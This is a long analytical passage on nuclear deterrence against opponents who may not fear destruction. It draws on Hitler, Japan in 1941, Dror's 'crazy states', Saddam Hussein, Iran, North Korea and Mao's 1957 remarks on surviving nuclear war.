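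Hitler had already expressed this indifference to Germany's future when he still had a great deal to lose. In November 1941 German armies were close to Moscow and occupied most of Europe. According to records that the historian Sebastian Haffner used in *The Meaning of Hitler*, Hitler told visiting foreign ministers that if the German people were one day no longer strong enough to sacrifice blood for their existence, they should perish, and that he would shed no tears for them. In the 1920s he had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany would be a world power or would not exist. These were only words, and he may have been posturing, but he did not adopt the attitude only at the end of the war, when he could expect defeat, capture and execution whatever he did.

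A defender should treat the two conditions differently. If an opponent has nothing left to lose, the defender can change that by offering him exile, an amnesty or a ceasefire that leaves him in office. But such an offer does not make a leader care about his nation's survival if he never has.

Even so, fear of retaliation may have kept Hitler from using nerve agents. Germany produced thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, which the Allies did not have, but never used it in battle. Historians have suggested several reasons, including a mistaken belief that the Allies could retaliate with nerve agents of their own. If that belief influenced Hitler, threats could deter him while he thought he might still win, because Allied gas attacks would have hurt his chances.

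Hitler's subordinates protected much of what he wanted destroyed. He had made regional party leaders responsible for the industrial plants and declared contrary orders void, as *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945) records. Speer then arranged for his own ministry to carry out the demolitions, which let it block them, according to RallyPoint's *On March 19, 1945, Adolf Hitler issues "Nero Decree"*. Speer also testified at Nuremberg, in a transcript published by Harvard Law School, that Hitler and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, planned to leave the Geneva Convention and fight on at all costs. Goebbels's state secretary had told Speer that the plan failed because military leaders resisted. These men still expected to live in Germany after the war. Brodie had hoped that a mad ruler's generals would show this kind of restraint. But it came very late, and demolishing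 a country's factories takes thousands of cooperative people several weeks, while launching a missile takes few people and little time.

### How much the opponent wants

Whether an opponent's aims are limited depends on how much he values them relative to the status quo, not on how much territory he wants or how ambitious his ideology is. A single province is a limited aim for a state that lives comfortably without it, but not for one that expects to collapse without it. If destruction is worth 0, the status quo is worth S and the prize is worth G, the threshold probability is 1 − S/G, so it depends only on the ratio of S to G.

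In *A World Restored* (1957), a study of European diplomacy after Napoleon, Henry Kissinger described a kind of state whose aims are not limited. A "revolutionary power", as he called it, rejects the international order itself, whereas other states accept the order and quarrel over their place in it. Kissinger wrote that a revolutionary power may sincerely feel threatened, but it differs from other states in that nothing can reassure it, because it will feel secure only when its rivals can no longer resist. Any settlement that leaves them intact is therefore worth little to it compared with total victory, even though it may still want very much to survive.

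American officials saw the Soviet Union in much this way at the start of the Cold War. NSC-68, a policy paper that Paul Nitze and other officials wrote for President Truman in 1950, attributed to Soviet leaders a "fanatic faith" and a wish to impose their authority on the rest of the world. It said they wanted first to keep absolute power in the Soviet Union, then to keep it in the territories they already controlled, and that they believed lasting security required eliminating effective opposition elsewhere.

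An opponent with that ranking would not pursue world domination if he were sure to lose his regime, but he might if he saw a good chance of escaping retaliation. Nitze and his colleagues warned that the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack once it had enough atomic bombs to cripple American forces by surprise, and they recommended a large military build-up. That advice was consistent with their view that the Soviet Union could be deterred, because an opponent that ambitious holds back only when retaliation is nearly certain.

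NSC-68 may have exaggerated Soviet ambitions. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that its purpose had been to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the top levels of government into a decision. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, objected at the time that NSC-68 gave too much weight to the drive for world domination and too little to the Soviet leaders' concern to protect their own regime. If Bohlen was right, a less perfect retaliatory force would have been enough to deter them.

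The political scientist Charles Glaser separates states by their motives instead of by how much they want. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he calls a state "greedy" if it would expand even when its safety didn't require it, and a "security seeker" if it wants only to be safe. Some states have both motives. A greedy state may want only one island and be willing to risk very little for it, while a security seeker may run enormous risks if it thinks its neighbours are about to destroy it. Separating states by motive is more useful for choosing a response, because extra weapons may deter a greedy state but convince a frightened one that an attack is coming, and concessions may calm the frightened state but encourage the greedy one to ask for more.

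### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States shows how a bad status quo can have the same effect as an enormous prize. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the Americans froze Japan's assets and in practice cut off the oil. Japan had reserves for about two years. In September the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without surgery, which was extremely dangerous but offered some hope of saving him. At a conference before the emperor on 5 November, the prime minister, Tōjō Hideki, predicted that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it waited.

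The surgeon's argument fits the threshold formula. Suppose a desperate state values the status quo at 20, victory at 100 and destruction at 0. It will attack unless it sees more than an 80% chance of retaliation. A contented but ambitious state that values the status quo at 90, victory at 450 and destruction at 0 has the same threshold. Since the units of utility are arbitrary and both states value the status quo at a fifth of victory, their preferences are the same. No one could tell the two states apart by watching which gambles they accepted.

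Scott Sagan made a similar case about 1941 in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988). He argued that Japan's leaders were choosing between two repugnant alternatives and had not simply gone mad. Washington meant its embargo partly as a deterrent, but it had made not fighting much worse for them.

In Glaser's terms, Japan's leaders were greedy as well as insecure, and their greed had produced much of their insecurity. They could probably have ended the oil embargo by giving up Japan's conquests, and on 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed terms that included withdrawal from China and Indochina. But they regarded the loss of China, after four years of war and very many Japanese deaths, as unbearable. Their status quo looked hopeless because they had already ruled out the peaceful way to improve it.

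Japan's leaders also did not expect annihilation. They hoped for quick victories, a strong defensive perimeter and an American public that would tire of the war and accept a compromise. The United States of 1941 could not credibly threaten to destroy Japan's cities within a day. A nuclear threat would have made attacking look more like certain destruction, so the Japanese decision is weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence than about deterrence in general. But it is good evidence that a government that wants its country to survive may attack a much stronger opponent if it thinks waiting is ruinous.

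### Combining the two conditions

An opponent who values survival may not have limited aims, and vice versa. The grid below shows what follows from each combination. "Values survival" means that the opponent ranks the status quo well above the destruction he would suffer in retaliation, whatever kind of survival he has in mind.

| | Limited aims | Unlimited aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Values survival** | The standard Cold War opponent. A modest chance of retaliation deters him. | The ambitious opponent. Only near-certain retaliation deters him. |
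| **Does not value survival** | The willing martyr. Punishment does not deter him, but he has little reason to attack unless cornered. | The actor beyond punishment. The defender has to stop him physically. |

The standard opponent is the one for whom Brodie's claim holds. He becomes dangerous mainly if he badly misjudges the odds or expects to be attacked.

The margin is much thinner for the ambitious opponent, and even a 2% chance of escaping retaliation can tempt him. A defender with submarines at sea may be able to persuade him that destroying its cities would almost certainly bring retaliation. It will have more trouble persuading him that it would accept losing those cities to avenge an ally. He may therefore attack the defender's allies but not its homeland. The Soviet Union, as NSC-68 described it, would have posed this problem in Western Europe.

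A willing martyr is usually less dangerous than he looks. Suppose he values both destruction and the status quo at 90, and a successful attack at 100. Attacking then gains him at most 10, and only if he escapes retaliation. The effort of organising an attack, the deaths of followers or the risk of a mutiny could be enough to stop him, and a defence that made success unlikely would reduce his expected gain further. But if the defender's pressure lowers the value of the status quo to 40, he gains at least 50 by attacking, even if retaliation is certain. Anami's speeches fit this second case, since he was holding out for better terms of surrender, not trying to conquer anyone. Castro came close to this position when he thought an invasion was imminent, and moved away from it once negotiations began.

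An actor with unlimited aims who does not value survival has a strong reason to attack at any level of risk. If he values destruction and the status quo as before and the prize at 10,000, an attack with a 1% chance of success is worth about 189 to him, more than twice the status quo. He is also hard to dissuade by denial. A missile defence that stopped 99 attacks in 100 would reduce the damage but would not convince him that attacking was pointless. The defender has to keep him from getting the weapons, take them away, or rely on subordinates who want to live. Hitler was this indifferent to destruction in his last months, but he no longer had a prize within reach.

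Both conditions are matters of degree, so real opponents fall between the cells of the table, and their position can change. Aims are limited only relative to the status quo, so a defender can push an opponent from the left column to the right by making the status quo worse, as the oil embargo did to Japan, even if the opponent's aims stay the same. For the same reason, a defender's threats work better when it leaves the opponent something worth keeping.

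### Threatening what the opponent values more than life

Louis René Beres, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that threats can work even on an actor who does not fear destruction. In *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour*, he and John Chain, a former commander of the American strategic bomber and missile forces, apply the idea to a future nuclear-armed Iran. They call a leadership "irrational" if it values some goals above national survival. Such a leadership may still rank its goals consistently, which makes it instrumentally rational. They advise the defender to find out what the leadership values most and threaten that. They reserve "crazy" for leaders whose behaviour is wholly unpredictable, to whom the method would not apply. They describe the method as more or less untried.

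In *Complex Determinations*, Beres (2020) suggests that some adversaries may fear death less than apostasy, shame or humiliation, including the charge of having defiled a sacred obligation. He concedes that deterrence could fail, with catastrophic results, against a state that values anything more than its own survival.

The idea fits the formula, because D is the value of everything that follows retaliation and so falls if retaliation would also destroy something the martyr loves. If he values destruction at 90 and the defender can threaten something worth 60 to him, D falls to 30. With the status quo at 90 and the prize at 100, a chance of retaliation above about 14% would then deter him. If the prize is worth 10,000, however, the threshold is still 99.4%. A successful threat of this kind gives the opponent a reason to fear retaliation but does not limit his aims.

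The United States tried a milder version against the Soviet Union. Under Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in 1980, American planners prepared to strike the Soviet leadership, its means of control and its military forces, because they thought Soviet leaders valued these more than their cities. But these leaders also wanted to live and stay in power, so the policy still threatened their survival, only more precisely. Since no war followed, nobody can say whether it deterred them better than the threat to cities had.

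To deter an actor who really does not fear death, the defender has to threaten something else he values, which it must be able to destroy but willing to spare if he complies. If he values a cause with followers in many countries, there is no single place to threaten. The defender could threaten a holy city, but destroying it would enrage millions of believers who had no part in the attack, and might confirm the actor's view of the struggle. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had a similar worry in 1945 when he kept Kyoto, Japan's old capital and a religious centre, off the list of targets for the atomic bomb. He thought that bombing it might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war. A government that values its reputation or obeys the laws of war would also struggle to make a threat against a holy city believable.

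Castro did place some values above safety, but his case shows how hard it would be to base a threat on them. He said in 1992 that he would have refused the missiles if they had been only for Cuba's defence. The danger worried him less than the damage to the revolution's image in Latin America, where Cuba would look like a Soviet base. An American government that knew this could have tried to deter him by threatening that image. It would have failed, because he ranked his duty to the socialist bloc above it. To choose the right threat, the Americans would have needed to know how he ranked his values as well as what they were.

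Humiliation provoked Castro rather than deterring him. After the settlement, American aircraft kept flying over Cuba at about 100 metres. Castro found this intolerable and demoralising for his troops, and in mid-November he ordered his gunners to shoot the planes down. He expected an American counterattack and went to an air base to be with the men who would be firing. The low-level flights stopped before anyone had to fire. A leader who fears humiliation more than death may take great risks to end it once it has begun, so a threat to humiliate him can deter him only if he is not humiliated while he holds back.

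Japan's surrender comes closer to a success. Every member of the Supreme War Council wanted to save the throne, and some valued it above the lives of their countrymen. The Allies could have abolished it, but their reply of 11 August placed the emperor under the authority of an Allied commander and left the Japanese people to choose their eventual form of government. Hirohito thought this was enough, though Anami disagreed. The prospect of saving the throne gave Japan's leaders a reason to stop fighting that the threat of further destruction alone could not have given them.

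## Crazy states

After the Second World War, most nuclear deterrence strategists planned against an opponent far more cautious than Hitler. In 1971 Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked what would happen if another state with extreme goals, and willing to take extreme risks for them, acquired modern weapons. He called such states "crazy". American and Israeli officials have since made similar claims about Iraq, Iran and North Korea, often to argue that deterrence would be unreliable against them.

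### Dror's scales

Dror (1971), in *Crazy states*, used Nazi Germany as his main example. Clifton and Lustick (2026), in *Israel Justified Its Wars by Calling Enemies “Crazy”*, point out that he never defined "crazy" precisely and preferred to list typical goals, practices and beliefs. He applied the word to movements as well as states, since the Nazis had been a movement before they took power. He also distinguished craziness from irrationality, so a crazy state can be instrumentally rational. The states that worried him could plan, calculate and learn from their mistakes. In a passage that Middle East Forum's *Iran as a ‘Crazy State’* quotes, he wrote that a crazy state "can pick instruments which are highly effective" for its crazy goals.

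The US Army colonel David Jablonsky later applied the concept to Hitler's government in *Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough* (1991), which describes a scale for each dimension of craziness. A state's goals may range from little more than the status quo to destroying another state and killing its population. It may devote a small part of its budget to those goals or be ready to sacrifice its own existence for them. It may avoid risks or seek them out. Its choices may serve its goals well or badly. Its style may range from diplomacy to assassination, sabotage and genocide.

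Dror thought strategists were unprepared for states at the far end of these scales, partly because of what he called the "convex mirror effect", the habit of seeing every foreign country as a small or distorted United States. He also thought strategists had trouble imagining what a crazy state might do, and that giving such states ideas was undesirable. Jablonsky's example of misplaced familiarity is the British ambassador in Berlin, who wrote to London in February 1939 that Hitler would probably become more peaceful "if we handle him right". German troops occupied Prague the following month. Hertz writes in *A Crazy State* that critics called Dror's book a brilliant intellectual exercise with little connection to reality.

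The dimensions affect deterrence very differently. A 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an opponent who values the status quo at 90, a successful attack at 100 and destruction at 0.

| Dimension | Crazy extreme | Effect on deterrence by punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Destroying another state | Only near-certain retaliation works if he values the prize far above the status quo |
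| Commitment | Sacrificing the nation | Punishment fails if destruction looks no worse to him than the status quo |
| Risk-taking | Danger as a way of life | He needs a higher chance of retaliation to hold back |
| Means and ends | Choices unrelated to goals | Threats may have no influence on what he does |
| Style | Terror, assassination, genocide | None in itself |

If the opponent is so committed to his cause that he values destruction at 80, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. If he instead enjoys danger, so that attacking is worth an extra 5 to him whatever the outcome, it rises only to 15%. A government that murders prisoners and seizes embassies still has a threshold of 10% if it values the three outcomes as before. Style can matter indirectly, because an attacker who uses terrorists or saboteurs may hope that nobody will trace the attack to him. But cruelty and contempt for diplomatic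 custom are the easiest kinds of craziness to see from abroad, so they tend to influence judgements about deterrence more than they should.

Hitler scored high on every scale, yet Jablonsky found that he sometimes connected means to ends. His armaments plans of 1938–39 would have required crude oil reserves larger than the world's annual production, and his government killed skilled Jewish metalworkers when its factories were short of labour. These failures weakened Germany, but they did not make Hitler indifferent to threats. He forbade his forces to move gas munitions beyond Germany's pre-war borders, to prevent their accidental use. Late in the war he forbade retreating troops to blow up chemical dumps, because the Allies might mistake the explosions for the start of gas warfare.

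Jablonsky concluded that deterrence can work against a crazy state if it is at least somewhat instrumentally rational, but that retaliation has to look certain because a high probability may not be enough. He quotes Herman Kahn's advice to give deterrence a safety margin so large that even an irresponsible leader notices it. Jablonsky also wanted governments to stop such states from acquiring dangerous weapons, if necessary by destroying their facilities in peacetime, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

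The label is easy to apply too broadly. A Hebrew edition of Dror's book appeared at the end of 1973, just after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. According to Clifton and Lustick, a new chapter described almost all Arab states as crazy, partly crazy or liable to become so. Jablonsky notes that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had gone to war expecting that even a military defeat might improve his political position. Sadat signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. Clifton and Lustick now apply Dror's criteria to Israel under Benjamin Netanyahu, citing its aims in Gaza and across the region. Their article is as polemical as the chapter they criticise, and neither establishes how the governments it condemns rank their own destruction against other outcomes or how likely they think retaliation is.

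### Saddam Hussein

In 2002 the Bush administration argued that it had to overthrow Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, before he acquired nuclear weapons. He had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and his forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds. Record (2003) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage as saying that the "unrelenting drive to possess weapons of mass destruction" made their use against the United States or its interests inevitable. Record objected that Armitage was inferring intent from capability. The administration did not reason this way about North Korea, although Record considered its leader, Kim Jong Il, if anything less predictable than Saddam.

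Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made a more careful case. He called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal", meaning that Saddam wanted to live but misjudged his chances and ignored the likelihood of disaster. In terms of the threshold formula, Saddam had an ordinary fear of destruction but greatly underestimated its probability.

Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, argued from Saddam's record that he could be deterred. A later version of their argument, Prospect's *An unnecessary war* (2003), described him as "eminently deterrable". When Saddam invaded Iran in 1980, its revolutionary government was urging Iraqis to overthrow him, and purges had weakened its army. When he invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq was deeply in debt, partly to Kuwait, and he blamed Kuwait for keeping oil prices low. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador told him that Washington had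 no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. The United States had made no clear threat, so the invasion did not show that he would ignore one. He had also used chemical weapons only on people who could not retaliate in kind.

This reply is strong against the claim that Saddam would have attacked the United States with a nuclear weapon, but weaker against Pollack's argument. Saddam expected a quick victory over Iran and got an eight-year war. In January 1991 he kept his army in Kuwait although more than half a million coalition troops were waiting to expel it. The coalition, like the Allies in 1945, was trying to make an opponent give in rather than deter him, but Saddam still misjudged what it would do to his army.

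Iraq's restraint with chemical weapons in 1991 is the closest thing to a test. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister in Geneva and brought a letter in which President Bush warned that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields or sponsoring terrorism against the coalition. Iraq fired missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia and set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, but it did not use its chemical weapons. Because Iraq burned the wells despite the warning, the warning alone cannot explain why it held back its chemical weapons. It may also have held back because coalition troops had protective equipment and because the coalition stopped fighting without marching on Baghdad.

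American forces captured thousands of hours of Saddam's recorded meetings after they invaded Iraq in 2003. Benjamin Buch and Scott Sagan found that he greatly overestimated his chemical and biological weapons and believed they had deterred the United States from overthrowing him in 1991. He said people would have called him stupid if he had used these weapons when his regime's existence was not at stake. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), the political psychologist Rose McDermott takes this remark as a sign that he cared more about what people thought of him than about the destruction he might have provoked. The remark also fits a ruler who was saving his strongest weapons for a last resort. If so, he could be deterred, but a threat to remove him might have made him use them.

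The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki used the recordings to study why Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons. In a 2011 article they reported that in the late 1970s and early 1980s he had talked of using an Iraqi bomb to deter an Israeli nuclear strike while Arab armies fought a long conventional war to recover territory. The plan was aggressive, and it depended on Israel's leaders being deterrable. It also required Saddam to be confident that Israel would accept a conventional defeat without using nuclear weapons, the kind of optimism Pollack had worried about. Brands and Palkki did not find a plan for an unprovoked nuclear attack on Israel.

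So the recordings do not justify Armitage's certainty, but they are not completely reassuring. They also cannot show how Saddam would have behaved with a nuclear weapon, because he never had one. By 2003 he no longer had usable chemical weapons either, and interviews with his former officials suggest that until very late he doubted the Americans would come all the way to Baghdad.

Söderblom (2004), in *Unnecessary Wars*, points out that calling an enemy mad was useful to advocates of war. If the risk of annihilation will not deter an enemy, waiting for him to attack makes no sense, and war is no longer a last resort. Söderblom asks why Washington did not worry about Saddam's sanity in the 1980s, when it was helping him against Iran. That inconsistency is a good reason to distrust officials' later claim that he was mad, though they could have been opportunistic in the 1980s and right in 2002.

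### Iran

Bernard Lewis, a historian of the Middle East, made a more radical argument about Iran in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2006. He argued that some Iranian leaders might welcome a war that destroyed their country. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad often spoke of the return of the Hidden Imam, a ninth-century religious leader whom most Shia Muslims expect to reappear before the end of the world. Lewis thought that Ahmadinejad and his followers believed the final struggle had already begun. For people who believed that, he wrote, the prospect of mutual assured destruction would encourage an attack.

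Lewis pointed to 22 August, a date by which Iran had promised to answer proposals about its nuclear programme. That year it coincided with the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to Jerusalem, and Lewis suggested that it might seem a fitting date for an attack on Israel, though he said this was far from certain. No attack came, so his specific warning was wrong. This did not refute his general argument, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. Moreover, Iran's armed forces answered to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rather than to Ahmadinejad.

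An article from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank that campaigns against Iran's government, lists other signs of craziness. Iranian officials reportedly detained 14 squirrels as spies in 2007, and a general later accused Israel of interfering with Iran's clouds. But the article suggests that such stories may frighten the public and distract it from economic trouble. Even if the officials believed them, that would not show whether Iran's leaders want to survive. The human wave attacks of the Iran–Iraq war are more relevant, since thousands of young Iranians volunteered for near-certain death. But their commanders were sacrificing them to defend and strengthen the state.

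In *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), the security analyst Andrew Grotto examined the claim that Iran would accept national destruction for religious reasons. He argued that a claim so at odds with how states usually behave needed strong evidence, and he found that its proponents had supplied very little. The end of Iran's war with Iraq supports him. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, had treated the war as a religious duty. But in July 1988, when continuing it endangered his state, he accepted a ceasefire that left Saddam Hussein in power, a decision he compared to drinking poison.

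Kenneth Waltz went further in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, a 2012 article for *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that "perfectly sane ayatollahs" ran Iran and wanted to survive like any other leaders. He blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly there and thought an Iranian bomb would restore a balance. Critics could accept his view of the ayatollahs but still reject his conclusion, because Iran supported armed groups in several countries and might have expected less punishment for their attacks if it had a nuclear weapon. Saddam's plan for a conventional war under nuclear cover shows that a ruler who wants to survive may still find aggressive uses for a bomb.

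The claim that Iran could not be deterred became part of the case for attacking it. In 2009, shortly before he became Israel's prime minister again, Netanyahu told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that the world should not let a "messianic apocalyptic cult" control atomic bombs. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and that Israel was removing a threat to its survival. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The uranium claim concerned only Iran's capability, so the argument for immediate war also depended on a view of what Iran's leaders would do with a bomb.

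Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the next day Iran attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning. The attack killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so. Leaders who wanted a war of annihilation would hardly have warned their strongest enemy. Iran's conduct fits leaders who wanted to be seen to retaliate but also wanted the Americans to stop attacking.

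But these leaders had no nuclear weapons, so the episode shows only how they used conventional ones. They may have held back because they were weak, or because they thought their government would survive if they did. Clifton and Lustick point out that some Israeli publicity during the war evoked Iran's monarchy with lions, a sun and the flag of the last shahs. Rulers who become convinced that an enemy means to overthrow them have less to lose, so their restraint in an earlier war is poor evidence of how they would then behave. Iran's conduct is strong evidence against the idea that its leaders sought destruction in June 2025, but much weaker evidence against the fear that a cornered government might use whatever weapons it had.

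### North Korea

American officials had similar doubts about North Korea in 2017, when it tested its most powerful nuclear device and missiles that could probably reach the United States. In August the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, asked on television how classical deterrence theory could apply to such a regime. He mentioned its brutality towards its own people, its threats to its neighbours and the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport.

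Most of this evidence concerns style. Killing a possible rival is wicked, but a ruler who cared a great deal about staying alive and in power might do it, as Stalin did. The murder in Malaysia does suggest that Kim was willing to risk a diplomatic crisis, but he faced nothing like the retaliation that would follow a nuclear attack.

Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the CIA's Korea Mission Center, gave a different account at a conference in Washington that October. He called Kim a very rational actor with a clear purpose, who wanted to rule for a long time and die peacefully in his own bed, and said he thought Kim was the last person who wanted a war on the peninsula. Lee's view explains why Kim spent so much on a nuclear force that could deter an American invasion, and why he could negotiate with President Trump in 2018 and 2019 after exchanging threats with him.

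Two serious dangers remain under Lee's account, and neither requires Kim to be crazy. Narang and Sagan argue that North Korea may not believe its weapons could survive an American first strike, particularly since the United States refuses to accept being vulnerable to North Korea. If Kim expected such a strike, he might think it better to use his weapons than to wait and risk losing them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. This threat is meant to protect Kim and makes sense only if his enemies can be deterred, but it also makes a false report of an attack on him extremely dangerous.

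### Rulers whom nobody restrains

McDermott argues more broadly that personalist leaders, whom no party, army or institution effectively constrains, are harder to deter than other leaders. Her argument does not depend on any one ruler wanting destruction. Her examples include Saddam, Kim and Libya's Muammar al-Qaddafi.

Personalist leaders depend on relatives and loyal followers, so few people around them can block a bad decision or are willing to point it out. Jablonsky repeats a story about a cabinet meeting in 1982, when Iraq was losing to Iran. The health minister suggested that Saddam step down temporarily to make a ceasefire easier. Saddam invited him into another room, the others heard a shot, and Saddam came back alone. The story may be embellished, but Saddam did have the minister executed that year. Advisers who remember such a death will not volunteer that the enemy is stronger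 than the ruler thinks. McDermott expects personalist leaders to learn poorly as a result, because they hear little except agreement and come to take it as normal.

The lack of restraint also gives a ruler's emotions more influence. McDermott concentrates on pride and shame, which she argues depend more on other people's opinions than on a person's own sense of right and wrong. She cites experiments by Daniel Sznycer and colleagues, who compared reactions to embarrassing acts in 15 small-scale societies. The shame people felt closely matched how much less their neighbours would think of them. In another experiment, people who had contributed generously to a common fund still felt ashamed if the group excluded them. A ruler humiliated in public by an enemy may therefore want revenge even if he believes he did nothing wrong, and nobody can make him wait until he has calmed down.

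Finally, McDermott thinks that personalist rulers care more about their security at home than about dangers from abroad, because they may be killed if they lose power. Like the leaders Goemans studied, they may prolong a conflict to avoid that.

These mechanisms would affect different parts of the threshold formula. Flattering advisers make a ruler underestimate retaliation, a desire for revenge makes attacking worth more to him, and fear of a coup makes holding back worth less. None of them makes him indifferent to dying. A self-centred ruler may even fear death more than a committed ideologue does, because he has no cause he expects to outlive him. The defender's difficulty is getting an accurate warning to him and leaving him a way to back down without disgrace.

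The argument as a whole has less evidence behind it than its parts do. Experiments on shame show that it works much the same way everywhere, so they do not show that personalist leaders feel it more strongly. McDermott also discusses Stalin, who had nearly complete control over a nuclear-armed state and did not use its weapons. She suggests that the huge Soviet bureaucracy gave the country some stability. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because after the fact one can usually find some institution that might have restrained a ruler. She also allows that some personalist leaders want nuclear weapons mainly for status, which could make these leaders less inclined to use the weapons for coercion.

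### A history of false alarms

Warnings about undeterrable states began long before Iraq. American officials called the Soviet leadership fanatical in 1950, and in 1964 some of them wanted to attack China's nuclear programme because they feared what Mao would do with a bomb. Gavin (2020) recounts in *How Dangerous?* that President Johnson instead asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee considered options ranging from attacking nuclear programmes to helping friendly countries build bombs. It recommended almost every measure against further spread except preventive attack, and its work prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

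Gavin thinks American fear of nuclear weapons has been out of proportion to the danger, and that efforts to counter the danger have sometimes done more harm than the threat itself. Mearsheimer and Rosato, quoted in The Misesian, write that, public posturing aside, there is "no evidence" that leaders seeking nuclear weapons were indifferent to their states' survival. The most feared states that got the bomb, including the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, have not used it in war.

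This record counts strongly against the most extreme predictions. Armitage spoke of inevitability, but if a fanatical government were sure to use any nuclear weapon it acquired, somebody would probably have used one by now. The record is a poor test, however, of the claim that some rulers are moderately harder to deter. Two of the most cited examples, Saddam and the Iranian leaders of 2006 and 2025, never had a bomb. Narang and Sagan observe that personalist rulers are especially likely to want nuclear weapons and especially likely to fail to build them, because they weaken the institutions that a large scientific project needs. Much of the evidence therefore doesn't cover the rulers for whom the question is most urgent.

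A clean record can prove little about the risk of nuclear use. Suppose the chance of nuclear use in war had been the same in every year since 1945. By the usual 95% standard, 81 years without such use would rule out an annual chance above about 3.6%. But a 3.6% annual chance would still make nuclear use more likely than not within 20 years. The Kims first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and their 20 years without nuclear use rule out only an annual chance above about 14%. There are good reasons to think the true figures may be far lower, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how leaders decide.

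Narang and Sagan doubt that the conditions behind the long period without nuclear use will last. They point out that newer nuclear states often have smaller forces that an enemy might destroy, and that more such states now face one another. In 2019 India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory, the first time one nuclear state had done this to another. Narang and Sagan think luck has played a large part in avoiding escalation. Gavin, who is far less alarmed, also says that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. He accepts that the expensive and aggressive policies he criticises may have helped prevent one.

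Fear that a rival can't be deterred can also help make it true, since a rival who expects to be attacked is harder to deter. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Saddam expanded his nuclear programme and hid it. Whether he would have built a bomb sooner without the raid is still disputed.

The best evidence about a feared ruler is usually a record of what he said in private when he had to make a decision. Outsiders have such a record for Saddam only because an army captured his recordings after the war over whether he could be deterred had begun.

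## Mao's remarks on surviving nuclear war, and China's conduct

Mao Zedong, who ruled China from 1949 until his death in 1976, said several times that his side could survive a nuclear war. Soviet and American officials took these remarks as a sign that ordinary threats might not restrain him. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened him with nuclear attack, so historians can compare his words with how he responded.

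### The Moscow speech

In November 1957 leaders of more than sixty communist parties met in Moscow. The Soviet Union had just launched the first two artificial satellites, and on 18 November Mao told the meeting that the "East Wind" of socialism was now stronger than the "West Wind" of imperialism. He complained that some communists still believed in American strength, and gave ten examples of Western failure or retreat, several of them at the hands of countries that produced far less steel.

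In *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), Mao estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and said that even this was probably too low. He called the prospect "very scary", but said "it would not be that bad even if it were a half", since the imperialists would have forced the war on the socialists. He recalled an argument with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, in which he had said that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would be socialist. He said the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

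Shortly before this, Mao had said that the socialist countries should use every means to secure fifteen years of peace. He expected that by the end of that time the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States, China would have overtaken Britain, and nobody would dare to fight the socialist countries. So he was describing a war that the other side might start, and he wanted to postpone it.

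This version comes from the Russian archives, so the English is a translation of a translation, and the exact words "not be that bad" are weak evidence of his wording. Mao also edited a Chinese text, which appears in English as *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (Mao, 1957). It omits both "not be that bad" and "very scary". Nehru becomes "a foreign statesman", half of mankind dies only "if the worst came to the worst", and Mao adds that the Chinese "desire peace". The edited passage is less callous, but Mao kept the main argument, so it was not just an impulsive remark.

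### Nehru, the Finnish ambassador and Gromyko

Mao and Nehru spoke in Beijing in October 1954. According to the Chinese minutes, Mao said that atomic bombs differed from older weapons only in killing more people, and Nehru disagreed. Mao also said that a war would wreck China's plans for industry and that the two countries should work to prevent one.

In January 1955 Mao told the Finnish ambassador, Carl-Johan Sundström, that the United States could not wipe out the Chinese with its small stock of atomic bombs. Even if American bombs blew up the earth, he said, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system. He added that China did not want war but would fight back if anyone invaded. That same month he and his colleagues decided to build their own bomb, a strong sign that they thought such weapons mattered.

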